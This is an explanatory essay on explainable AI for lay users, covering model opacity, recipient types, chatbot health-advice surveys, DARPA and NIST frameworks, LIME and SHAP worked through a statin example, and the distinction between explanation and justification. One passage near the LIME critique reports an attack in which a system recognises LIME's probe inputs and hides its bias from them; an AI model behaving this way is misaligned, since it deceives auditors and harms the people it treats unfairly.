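# Justification in explainable AI for non-expert users

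## Who receives AI advice and what they need to know about it

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), a field of computer science, try to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. The field matters because people act on these outputs. Lenders use AI systems to estimate whether an applicant will repay, some judges consult them before granting bail, and doctors use them to help choose a diagnosis or treatment. Members of the public ask chatbots similar questions. The systems respond with recommendations, which are outputs about what a person should do or believe, or how an institution should treat a person.

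People who receive advice from an AI system have to decide what to do with it. A patient can follow the advice or ignore it, and a loan applicant can accept a refusal or contest it. The ideal is appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is hard for people who cannot tell whether the advice is right, and looking inside the system rarely helps because most modern models are opaque.

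An explanation or a justification might help someone who receives advice from an AI system. An explanation describes how or why the system produced its output. A justification gives reasons for thinking the recommendation is correct or acceptable, however the system reached it. Critics of explainable AI argue that only people who already know the subject or the technology can judge such explanations, and that everyone else needs a justification. How strong this criticism is depends on who receives the advice.

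### Why a model is opaque even to its makers

A company can choose to keep its model secret, but a deeper kind of opacity remains even when every file is open. A programmer who writes the rule "refuse the loan if income is below this amount" knows why the program refuses. Nobody writes the rules of a neural network, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Its developers choose a general structure and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the training examples. The developers can read every parameter and repeat the arithmetic that led from an input to an output, but they still may not be able to say what the parameters stand for or which patterns in the examples produced them.

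Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) similarly write in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* that the mechanisms of such models may be well understood, but how a model picks up cues from its training data is seldom transparent, and the problem grows with the model's complexity. Simple models are easier to follow. Anyone who can add can use a table that estimates heart risk by assigning points for age, smoking and blood pressure, though following the sum doesn't guarantee that the points are right. Some researchers would use only models as readable as that. Gilpin and colleagues agree that a readable model is better, other things being equal, but point out that the task sometimes rules it out, as when a self-driving car has to respond in real time. Holding a conversation about someone's medication is also beyond a points table.

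Opacity matters more because models don't always rely on sensible cues. One common method of explanation highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Gilpin and colleagues note that on cancer scans, it can highlight the name of the hospital. A model that relies on the name has learned more about where patients are scanned than about tumours, so its answers might look accurate until another hospital starts using it.

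### Four recipients and two kinds of knowledge

A patient shown that scan could probably tell that a hospital's name is not a symptom. If the method had marked a patch of healthy tissue, she would not have known that anything was wrong, while a radiologist might have noticed at once. How people can use information about a model depends on what they already know. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish knowledge of the subject, such as medicine or lending, from knowledge of the technology. Four recipients of AI advice differ in how much of each they have.

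| Recipient | Relation to the system | Knowledge of the subject | Knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds, tests or repairs it | Varies | High |
| Domain expert | Uses its advice at work, as a doctor or loan officer does | High | Usually little |
| Non-expert user | Takes its advice without training in either field | Little | Little |
| Decision subject | Lives with a decision that the system made or influenced | Anything from none to high | Anything from none to high |

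Developers want information that helps them find faults, and they can work with raw technical detail. In an example from Gilpin and colleagues, the developer of an X-ray system might want to see particular weights and how activity flows through the network, while a radiologist would want to know about visual features of the image. A doctor warned of possible heart failure in a patient would want the relevant factors in order of importance, a comparison with other patients, and some idea of how the outlook would change if one factor changed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) says domain experts mainly want to know whether the outputs deserve trust and fit with their knowledge of the field. The doctor therefore has an opinion, or can at least form one, to compare with the advice.

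A non-expert user has much less knowledge to check the advice against. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that explanation for patients is less about collaboration or justification and more about building confidence, assessing risk and guiding action. But justification matters here too, because building a patient's confidence helps her only if there are good grounds for it. The same paper warns against systems that gain trust without deserving it, and people who cannot check the advice themselves are the most exposed to such systems.

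Unlike the other three roles, the decision subject is defined by position alone. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, apply the term to people affected by decisions that someone else makes with a system's help, such as loan applicants or defendants seeking bail. A cardiologist who is refused a mortgage is a decision subject, highly trained but not in anything that helps with credit scoring. People in this position may want to know why the decision went as it did, how to get a better one next time, or whether they have grounds to challenge it. The institution may not want them to know too much. A lender, for instance, may worry that applicants who understand its scoring system will game it.

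One person can fill several of these roles. Someone who plans a drive with a phone app operates the system, makes the decision and lives with the result. The roles are harder to assign in medicine. Tomsett and colleagues report disagreeing among themselves about who makes the decision when a doctor consults a system about treatment. The doctor acts on the output and is professionally accountable for it, but the patient makes the final decision about whether to be treated.

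Calling anyone a "non-expert" is also open to a fair objection. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, reject a single scale from novice to expert because it leaves out what people learn from their own lives. They add personal knowledge to formal training and practical skill, and it includes memories of similar events and a sense of how one is likely to react. A patient may know that a certain drug made her ill ten years ago, or that she always gives up on daily tablets by the spring. "Non-expert" is still a useful word for someone trained in neither the subject nor AI, as long as nobody takes it to mean someone with nothing to contribute.

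### The trouble with "end user"

Research on explainable AI often groups these people together as "end users". *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design framework for explanations, uses the term for anyone without technical knowledge of AI, including drivers as well as doctors, judges and bankers. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (2021), a study of the European Central Bank, applies it to people who use a system's results, people affected by those results and, at times, the general public. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) describes a "user community" that includes an insurance company's staff, its director and its clients. Suresh and colleagues point out that doctors, other medical staff and patients may all count as end users of the same medical tool, although they need different things from it.

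Loose use of the term "end users" makes evidence easy to misread. An explanation that helped "end users" may have helped cardiologists, which doesn't mean it would help their patients. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies that tested AI explanations on people in healthcare. Of these, 75 involved people with formal medical knowledge, including medical students. Only eight drew on personal experience, mostly that of patients, and only three examined how people who had lived with a particular condition dealt with the explanations. Some of the imbalance is due to the review's selection criteria, which excluded 18 papers because the participants had no relevant knowledge for the task, such as people without medical training who judged predictions about breast cancer.

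Outside healthcare, by contrast, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts. Many are crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and according to the survey they may not behave as people do in real use. For example, a crowd worker who judges a stranger's loan application has no loan at stake. Lay people are therefore common in the research as a whole, but much of it records how they behave in roles they don't have in real life.

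For a long time, organisations that used explanations of AI outputs rarely gave them to lay people. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews with such organisations, found that engineers and data scientists were the main audience for explanations of single outputs, which they used to check models before release. Few of those explanations reached end users or the people affected by the decisions.

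### Advice from chatbots

When that study appeared, lay people usually received AI advice through someone such as a doctor or bank clerk. Much of it now comes directly from chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use extended beyond young people, with a share of 32% among those aged 50 to 64, but fell to 17% among those aged 65 and over.

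More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. In July, OpenAI announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that eligible users in the United States could connect their medical records to the chatbot, so it can now use their own test results when answering.

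Most people who use chatbots this way are satisfied. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. According to Good Morning America, a poll by the health research organisation KFF found that 56% of people who turn to AI for health information at least monthly feel confident that they can tell what is true from what is false. Neither result is strong evidence that the advice was right, because people who cannot check an answer independently can mistake bad advice for helpful advice.

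Many of these users can consult an expert. West Health (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 US adults and found that over half of recent users research health questions with AI before or after they see a doctor. Even so, they often receive the AI's advice alone. Older systems might return a score and perhaps a list of factors, while a chatbot will give reasons in fluent prose whenever somebody asks for them. But those reasons are another output of the same opaque model.

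### An invented case: the statin

Suppose a 58-year-old woman who feels well and has no medical training asks an AI system whether she should take a statin, a drug that lowers the risk of heart attack and stroke by lowering cholesterol. She enters her age, blood pressure and latest cholesterol results. The system estimates that she has a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years and recommends the drug.

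A risk of 12% means that of 100 people in her situation, about 12 would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. She cannot tell from her own future whether the figure was correct. A heart attack at 63 would be compatible with a risk of 5%, 12% or 30%, and so would ten years without a heart attack or stroke. She is therefore in a worse position to check the advice than a driver with a route planner, who finds out within the hour whether the road was clear.

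The system has also given her an estimate and a recommendation, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. The 12% could be accurate and the drug still a poor choice, perhaps because of another medicine she forgot to mention, or because she would rather accept a risk of that size than take a tablet every day. She might reasonably ask four questions.

- How did the system get 12%? This asks for an explanation, an account of which facts about her the model used and how they led to the figure.
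- Is 12% right? This asks for a justification, such as evidence that among many people with the same estimate about 12 in 100 did go on to have a heart attack or stroke.
- Is the drug right for her? This asks for a justification too, one that sets the expected benefit against the side effects and her own wishes.
- Why should she believe any of it? This asks for a justification that may have little to do with her case, such as who tested the system and what they found.

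Explainable AI has mostly dealt with questions such as how a system got its figure. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) list six types of user question that explanations address: how, why, why not, what if, how to and what else. The list does not include "Is it right?" An answer to one of the six may help a user judge whether the figure is right, especially if the user is a doctor, who knows roughly how much blood pressure ought to matter in a woman of 58.

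People who receive AI advice may not ask for a justification. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations volunteered by a panel of Americans, found that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of conversations about politics. People may well be more careful about their health, but the figure suggests that users will seldom see a justification that is given only on request.

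Her situation would be different again if someone else ran the system. Her doctor, a domain expert, might consult it and pass on the advice. An insurer might use the same 12% to set the price of a policy. She would then be a decision subject, with no recommendation to accept or decline. She might never learn of the figure, but if she did, her concern would be whether she could contest it. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026), 72% of US adults say it is extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them when it uses AI in their care.

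## What explainable AI frameworks mean by an explanation

Almost everyone in the field agrees that AI systems should be able to explain their outputs, but there is little agreement on what an explanation is. Gilpin and colleagues call "explanation" a "suitcase word", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a word that holds several meanings at once. Several organisations and research groups have proposed definitions, which affect practice because engineers build what a framework requires and evaluators test for it. If a framework requires only an account of how a system reached its output, the woman considering a statin would get an answer to the first of her four questions and perhaps to none of the others.

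### DARPA and the user's picture of the system

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a four-year programme on explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented the plan to prospective contractors in August 2016, and work began in May 2017. Eleven teams developed techniques and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

Many early AI systems reasoned by explicit logical steps and could print the steps behind a conclusion. Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that these printouts disappointed users, partly because a summary of a system's inner workings is not enough to make it comprehensible. DARPA wanted a system to give its rationale, show where it is strong and weak, and give the user an idea of how it will behave in future. In one of the programme's illustrations, an ordinary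 system labels a picture "cat" with a probability of 93%. An explainable one adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and its user then knows why it chose that label over another and when to trust it.

Gunning and Aha expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain. DARPA funded three approaches to this problem. Some teams modified neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise. Others used more readable kinds of model from the start. A third group fed inputs to an opaque model and recorded its outputs until they could infer a simpler model that behaved in roughly the same way. This third approach produces post hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has produced its output, without changing the model.

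The programme judged explanations by their effect on users. It measured whether people found an explanation clear and useful, whether it helped them do their task better, and whether they trusted the system to the right degree. It also tested users' "mental model", or their understanding of how the system works, for instance by asking them to predict what it would do next. A user can get a perfect score on that prediction test even when the system is wrong, if she correctly predicts its mistakes.

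By 2021 DARPA's teams had run studies with 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek's retrospective presentation on the programme, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, lists the main lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases. Turek gives no effect sizes. Users' preference for explanations is weak evidence that they work, since people can like a system that explains its decisions and still accept its mistakes.

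### NIST's four principles

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) define an explanation more broadly, as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". They also set out four principles for systems meant to be explainable.

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or unintelligible reason would satisfy it.
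- *Meaningful*: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output. Other researchers call this faithfulness.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system works only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output. A program for identifying birds should decline to name a species when somebody shows it an apple, or a bird too blurred to identify.

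Phillips and colleagues separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. The method that highlighted a hospital's name on cancer scans explained the model accurately, even though the model was using a bad cue. The principle of knowledge limits comes closer to addressing the patient's question of whether 12% is right, because a system that declines cases outside its range gives people some reason to believe the answers it does give. It was also the least developed of the four principles. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues found so little work on testing it that they left it out of their review of evaluation methods.

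Accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict. A neuroscientist might describe a new finding in full detail to a colleague but give her parents only the gist, which is easier for them to understand but less complete. NIST therefore allows an explanation to be brief if the situation calls for it. Its example is a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", where the words "Tornado Warning" serve as the explanation. These words don't describe how forecasters decided to issue the alert, but they give the public a reason to take shelter, which makes them a justification in the sense used here. NIST's definition covers both justifications and descriptions of how a system works, although its accuracy principle applies only to the descriptions.

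### How people explain things to each other

The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed work in philosophy, psychology and social science on how people explain things to each other. According to Jin and colleagues' summary, he found that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people explain why one thing happened and not another. The patient may want to know why her figure is 12% when her sister's is 6%, rather than everything behind her 12%. Explanations are also selected, in that people pick one or two causes from many, and the choice may be biased. Explanation is also social, because speakers adjust what they say to what the listener needs and already knows.

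*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme, draws on linguistics to suggest leaving out what a listener already understands, because explaining it may lead her to conclude that she had misunderstood it. The review also cites experiments in which a learner's goals determined what counted as a good explanation.

Miller's account describes the kinds of explanation people find natural, which may not describe a model accurately. If a model combines 200 inputs and an explanation names two, the explanation suits human habits but omits the other 198. Whether the omission matters depends on how much those inputs contributed.

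Jin and colleagues looked for forms of explanation that people can follow and software can produce. They criticise earlier design guides for starting from what users want, which algorithms may be unable to supply. Their framework, EUCA, starts from the outputs of existing explanation methods and keeps only the twelve forms that need no technical knowledge. Three describe features, the pieces of information a model uses, such as age. Three give examples, two state rules and four give supplementary information about the input, the output, the training data and the system's performance. The researchers turned these forms into cards and had 32 lay people use them to design explanations for decisions in health, safety, finance and education. Performance differs from the other forms because how often a system has been right is not part of how it reached a particular output, though the patient would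 want to know it before she believed the 12%.

### LIME, a simple model of one small region

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known post hoc methods, explains one output at a time. For example, an engineer could use it to explain the model's output of 12% for the patient.

1. The software invents several hundred patients by varying her details. One is 57 with the same blood pressure, another is 60 with a lower one, and a third is 75 with a much higher one.
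2. It runs each invented patient through the opaque model and records the estimate.
3. It gives each result a weight according to how closely that invented patient resembles the real one, so the 57-year-old counts for a lot and the 75-year-old for very little.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted results, usually one that multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds everything up.

The numbers in the formula are the explanation. For patients like her, each extra year of age might add about 0.4 percentage points to the estimate. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, blacks out different combinations of them and records how the output changes.

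Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, give the mathematics. In slightly simplified notation, LIME chooses the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model and z stands for each invented patient. The squared term is the gap between the two models' estimates for that patient, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of the simple model, which stops the method from returning a formula nobody can read. Babic and Cohen point out that how to measure closeness or complexity, and which models count as simple, are not mathematically determined. Two competent engineers could make different choices and give the patient different explanations of the same 12%.

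### Shapley values and the patient's 12%

SHAP, a rival to LIME, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Each input receives a Shapley value, its average contribution to the output. This is a form of feature attribution, which gives every input a number for its share in the result. The value for input i is

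φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. There are n inputs, and |S| of them are in S. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's own values and the others have default values, such as those of an average patient. The last bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The fraction before it weights this change by the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

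The formula is simpler than it looks. Suppose the statin system used only age and blood pressure. It gives 7%, the baseline, when both are at their default values. It gives 10% with the patient's age and the default blood pressure, 8% with her blood pressure and the default age, and 12% with both of her own values. Her details can be entered in two orders, with either age or blood pressure first.

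| Order | Change from age | Change from blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 7% to 10%, or 3 points | 10% to 12%, or 2 points |
| Blood pressure first | 8% to 12%, or 4 points | 7% to 8%, or 1 point |
| Average | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |

The two averages add up to 5 points, the full difference between 7% and 12%. The order matters because age and blood pressure add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. Alone, age adds 3 points and blood pressure adds 1. The remaining point appears only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. The amount of computation grows quickly with more inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible sets, so software usually approximates the averages.

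The patient can see from these numbers that her age moved the system's estimate more than twice as far as her blood pressure did. If she had mistyped her age, a surprisingly large figure for age might lead her to notice the error. This is useful, but it doesn't help her much in making a decision.

The attributions would still add up if the estimate were badly wrong. A system that doubled everyone's risk would produce attributions of 7 points and 3 points, in the same proportion and with no visible sign of the error. The attributions also depend on the baseline, so comparing her with a healthy 40-year-old would change them even though the patient and the model stayed the same. If she entered the default blood pressure and kept her age, the estimate would fall from 12% to 10%, a drop of 2 points rather than the 1.5 attributed to blood pressure. Lowering her actual blood pressure might reduce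 her risk by some other amount, because a model can learn that two things occur together without learning that one causes the other. Jin and colleagues warn that feature attribution creates an "illusion of causality" and advise designers to alert users to it. The attributions also don't cover statins. They divide up her risk, but her decision depends on how much of that risk the drug would remove and what its downsides are.

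### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a traveller who missed a train would have caught it by reaching the platform 15 minutes earlier. The software looks for an input that changes the model's answer and is as close as possible to the real one. If the statin system recommends the drug whenever its estimate exceeds 10%, the patient could learn that the system would not have recommended it with the default blood pressure.

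A counterfactual is contrastive in Miller's sense, and people can follow it without doing arithmetic. It also lets a company explain an output without revealing how its model works. But there are usually many counterfactuals for one output, so someone has to choose among them. For example, the model would also not have recommended a statin if the patient had been younger, but knowing this doesn't help her. A counterfactual also doesn't show that 10% is a sensible threshold for prescribing a statin. Jin and colleagues list counterfactuals among the forms of explanation that lay people may find confusing, even though they look like one of the simplest.

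To explain an output with similar examples, the software measures the distance between the patient's details and those of other people, often people in the training data, and shows the nearest few with the system's output for each. One DARPA project, by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, chose examples to teach radiologists why a system had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung from a chest image. According to Turek, the radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the lung had collapsed. The examples succeeded as explanations, but the result also shows that even specialists can understand a system better than they understand the patient's condition.

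Similar cases can provide evidence about the estimate itself if they include what happened afterwards. For example, a system could show women similar to the patient who also received an estimate of about 12%, and note which of them later had a heart attack or stroke. Three or four cases would be far too few to distinguish a risk of 12% from one of 5%. Several thousand might be enough, but that would be a statistical test of the system rather than an explanation by example.

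### Whether a simplified account is a false one

LIME and SHAP both describe a complicated model through a simpler one that doesn't match it everywhere, since a simpler model that did could replace it. Babic and Cohen conclude that such explanations are rationalisations, "insincere-by-design", and they compare the software to a judge's clerk. A prisoner who has been refused parole asks the clerk why. The clerk doesn't know, so he looks through the morning's cases and sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. He tells the prisoner that he was refused because he lacked a diploma. That explanation fits the morning's decisions, as blue T-shirts would have if all the successful prisoners had worn them, but the diplomas may have had nothing to do with the decisions.

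The comparison is unfair to LIME in one respect, because LIME runs an experiment while the clerk only looks at past cases. To do the same, the clerk would have to send the same prisoner back to the judge with a diploma, then with a blue T-shirt, and write down each decision. If the T-shirt made no difference, he would leave it out of the explanation.

Babic and Cohen give a better example, an imaginary law school that uses a neural network to sort applicants by college grades and admission-test scores. On a graph of the two, the border between acceptance and rejection is a curve. The explanation is a straight line that runs close to the curve for average applicants but diverges from it at the edges. An applicant with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needed a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. She could spend a year preparing to reapply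 with the wrong target. Babic and Cohen acknowledge that LIME would draw a new line for each applicant, but they think this makes matters worse, because two rejected applicants who compared their explanations would find that the school had given them contradictory rules.

Defenders of post hoc methods reply that simplification is normal in science. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) discusses what he calls the rationalisation objection, which rests on the facts that the explaining model computes something quite different from the original and that the two sometimes give different outputs. He accepts both facts but denies that they rule out understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models, which are inaccurate by design. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, yet it helps people understand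 how gases behave. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) responds in the same way to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" and that nobody should use such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan observes that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth.

On this view, the law school's two lines need not contradict each other. Lines that touch a curve at different points can have different slopes, and each can be accurate near its own point. The school misleads people when it presents either line as its admission rule.

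*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts that these explanations don't fully capture a model's behaviour, but argues that they are still valuable as long as people know where and how they depart from it. Physicists meet this condition for the ideal gas law because they know it fails at high pressure and can measure by how much. An engineer can check an explanation in a similar way. Phillips and colleagues describe tests in which researchers delete the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important. If the model's answer hardly changes, the explanation marked the wrong parts. A patient with a bar chart of her risk factors can't run such a test, and the chart doesn't show where it stops being accurate.

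She also cannot detect a trick. Phillips and colleagues report an attack in which a developer builds a system that recognises the kind of invented cases LIME uses. The system gives harmless answers to those cases and biased answers to real people, so LIME's explanation shows no sign of bias.

Phillips and colleagues reviewed the psychological research and concluded that humans' explanations of their own judgements are also largely unreliable. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject an AI system for its poor explanations but accept a doctor's account without question, though it doesn't make a LIME explanation any more accurate.

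Even if the defenders are entirely right, a faithful explanation of a model doesn't show that the model's output is correct. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, a 2026 paper on the use of these methods in research, finds that they can suggest hypotheses about the world if outside evidence supports them, but can't establish on their own how the world is. A perfectly faithful account of how the model arrived at 12% would therefore not show the patient that 12% is her risk.

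### What the frameworks share and where they differ

The frameworks mainly treat an explanation as a description of the system. DARPA wanted users to be able to predict what the system would do, and NIST judges an explanation accurate if it matches the system's own process. EUCA's features, examples and rules all show what a model has learned. Miller's findings concern the form of an explanation, and designers have applied them to descriptions of models.

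The idea of justification does come up. In a diagram in Gunning and Aha's article, the system gives an explanation that "justifies" its recommendation, but the measures beside it cover the user's satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust, not whether the recommendation deserved support. Mueller and colleagues report the computer scientist Ed Felten's list of public concerns about algorithms. One is that people may understand perfectly well how an algorithm works and still want to know how it is consistent with a legal or moral code, which more detail about the algorithm would not tell them.

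The frameworks differ more clearly on who the explanation is for. DARPA's target was an "end user", but the examples in Gunning and Aha are an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's alerts to pursue and an operator who sends out autonomous vehicles, both of whom presumably know their jobs. By the end of the programme, Turek's list of audiences also included developers, policymakers and regulators. EUCA defines end users broadly enough to include both a surgeon and a first-time house seller, although the people who helped to design the framework were lay people.

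In medicine, there is disagreement about who explanations should be for. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI needs to be explainable. Some sceptics argue that an explanation simple enough for patients is of little use to doctors, and that post hoc methods can't yet serve both. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the audience is the clinician, who can put the explanation into plainer words for the patient, much as doctors do with laboratory reports. This approach depends on having a clinician, so it doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot about statins at home without one.

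The most recent international document, ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, addresses a wide audience. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published this technical specification on explainability in September 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as a guide to methods for meeting the explainability objectives of "stakeholders", and the Danish Standards entry, *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), lists academia, industry, policy makers and end users among them.

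Phillips and colleagues at NIST hold that whether an explanation is meaningful depends on the recipient's knowledge, experience and purpose, and can change as the recipient gets used to a system. Developers therefore have to test an explanation on the people who will receive it, but NIST lets developers decide who those people are. A hospital system whose explanations are intended for doctors can satisfy NIST's principle that explanations be meaningful even if no patient understands them. Even when a patient does understand an explanation, critics argue that only an expert could use what it reveals about the system to judge the advice.

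## What a justification is and how it differs from an explanation

Writers on AI describe the kind of reasons a justification gives using a distinction from the philosophy of action, which studies what people do and why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most philosophers in this field separate normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is one that led someone to act.

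The encyclopedia's example is a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. Ministers may have introduced it for that reason, or because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. A parent who wants to know whether the tax is a good idea needs to hear about obesity, while a voter deciding whether to trust the ministers needs to hear about the shares.

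Either kind of reason can exist without the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines jumping into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The belief gives him a motivating reason to jump, but nothing in fact favours jumping. If he hasn't noticed that the canal is frozen, he also has a reason not to jump that plays no part in his decision.

An explanation of an AI system's output describes what led to it, so it resembles an account of motivating reasons, although a model has no motives in the ordinary sense. A justification consists of normative reasons, which can conflict. Philosophers call a reason "pro tanto" if it counts in favour of an act but other reasons might outweigh it. For example, a woman has a pro tanto reason to take a statin if it lowers her risk of a heart attack, but a full justification also has to address the reasons against taking it.

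Philosophers disagree about whether normative reasons depend on what a person knows. Suppose you offer your guests a cake that, unknown to you, contains poison. Objectivists say the poison gave you a conclusive reason not to offer it. Perspectivists say you were justified because you had no way of knowing. Medical advice has to meet something like the perspectivist standard. Nobody can tell in advance whether a statin would prevent a heart attack in the 58-year-old patient, so advising her to take one can be right on the evidence even if she would never have had a heart attack.

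### The blood donor and the appeal court

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this distinction to argue that people affected by AI decisions need justifications. They think post hoc methods such as LIME are supposed to provide motivating reasons but usually fail to, while a justification only has to provide normative reasons, which people can give without examining the model's inner workings.

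In one example, a man called John fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood at a donation van visiting his university because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. He could ask his doctor for a test, but he can't be bothered. His plan would get him his answer, but he knows it would also put other people at risk when a safer test was available. An honest and complete explanation of what he did therefore does not justify it.

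In another of their examples, a child throws a rock at a window and a parent demands an explanation. The parent wants to know why the child thought throwing it was acceptable, not how the child's arm picked it up. This example is weaker than the blood donor example because a list of arm movements is neither a justification nor a motivating reason. "I was angry with my brother" would be a motivating reason, and many parents would want to hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a separate category of explanatory reasons, which explain an act but don't justify it and aren't what the person acted on. Feature attributions arguably belong in this category, because nobody weighed those numbers as reasons.

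Babic and colleagues also compare justification to the work of an appeal court. In American federal courts, an appeal judge generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors. She checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. She may suspect that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, but she doesn't investigate his psychology. Even he may not know the true causes of his decision, and several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same outcome.

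The same separation applies when a judge interprets a law. Suppose she must decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act covers wetlands. She may want to protect wetlands, but her interpretation is persuasive only if she has good evidence, for instance about whether wetlands connect to rivers or what the drafters intended.

The comparison has limits, because courts do care about motives when somebody shows that a judge took a bribe, however good the written reasons are. A trial judge also wrote the reasons under review and answers for them, whereas an AI system may produce only a score, so that someone else has to find reasons for it afterwards. Babic and colleagues don't see the delay as a problem, since a consideration that favours a decision favours it no matter when somebody points it out. But they want people to write the justifications, because they doubt that software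 can settle which values should prevail.

### Tom and the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues' main example is an AI system that ranks patients waiting for a kidney when there are not enough kidneys for everyone. A patient called Tom is near the bottom and demands to know why. LIME or SHAP would produce numbers from a simplified model. According to Babic and colleagues, those numbers would not reveal what determined the original system's ranking or show that Tom's place in it was fair.

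A justification would be based on the expected benefits and harms of putting Tom higher or lower. These depend on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many years of good health he would gain compared with the other patients. A justification might also exclude some factors whatever the consequences, such as his race or religion.

They then make the case more extreme. The queue now has 100 patients. Fifty are Black, in good health and aged between 21 and 30, while the other fifty are white, in poor health and aged between 51 and 60. The system puts every white patient ahead of every Black patient, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. This seems hard to justify, but Babic and colleagues consider one attempt. If a fair lottery had decided the order, someone could argue that the process treated everyone alike and that Tom was unlucky.

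A fair lottery would put all fifty white patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws, so Tom would have strong reason to doubt that a fair lottery had taken place. Normative reasons alone can't settle that doubt, because it is about how the system worked. A justification that appeals to a fair process therefore needs some facts about the process, and those facts belong to an explanation or an audit.

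Babic and colleagues consider a system justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms. "Sufficiently acceptable" leaves plenty of room for disagreement, and they accept that there can be more than one way to justify a decision. They also leave open whether to judge the process, the outcome or both. They think a lottery could be a justifiable way to hand out scarce vaccines in an emergency but would normally be a wrong way to allocate kidneys.

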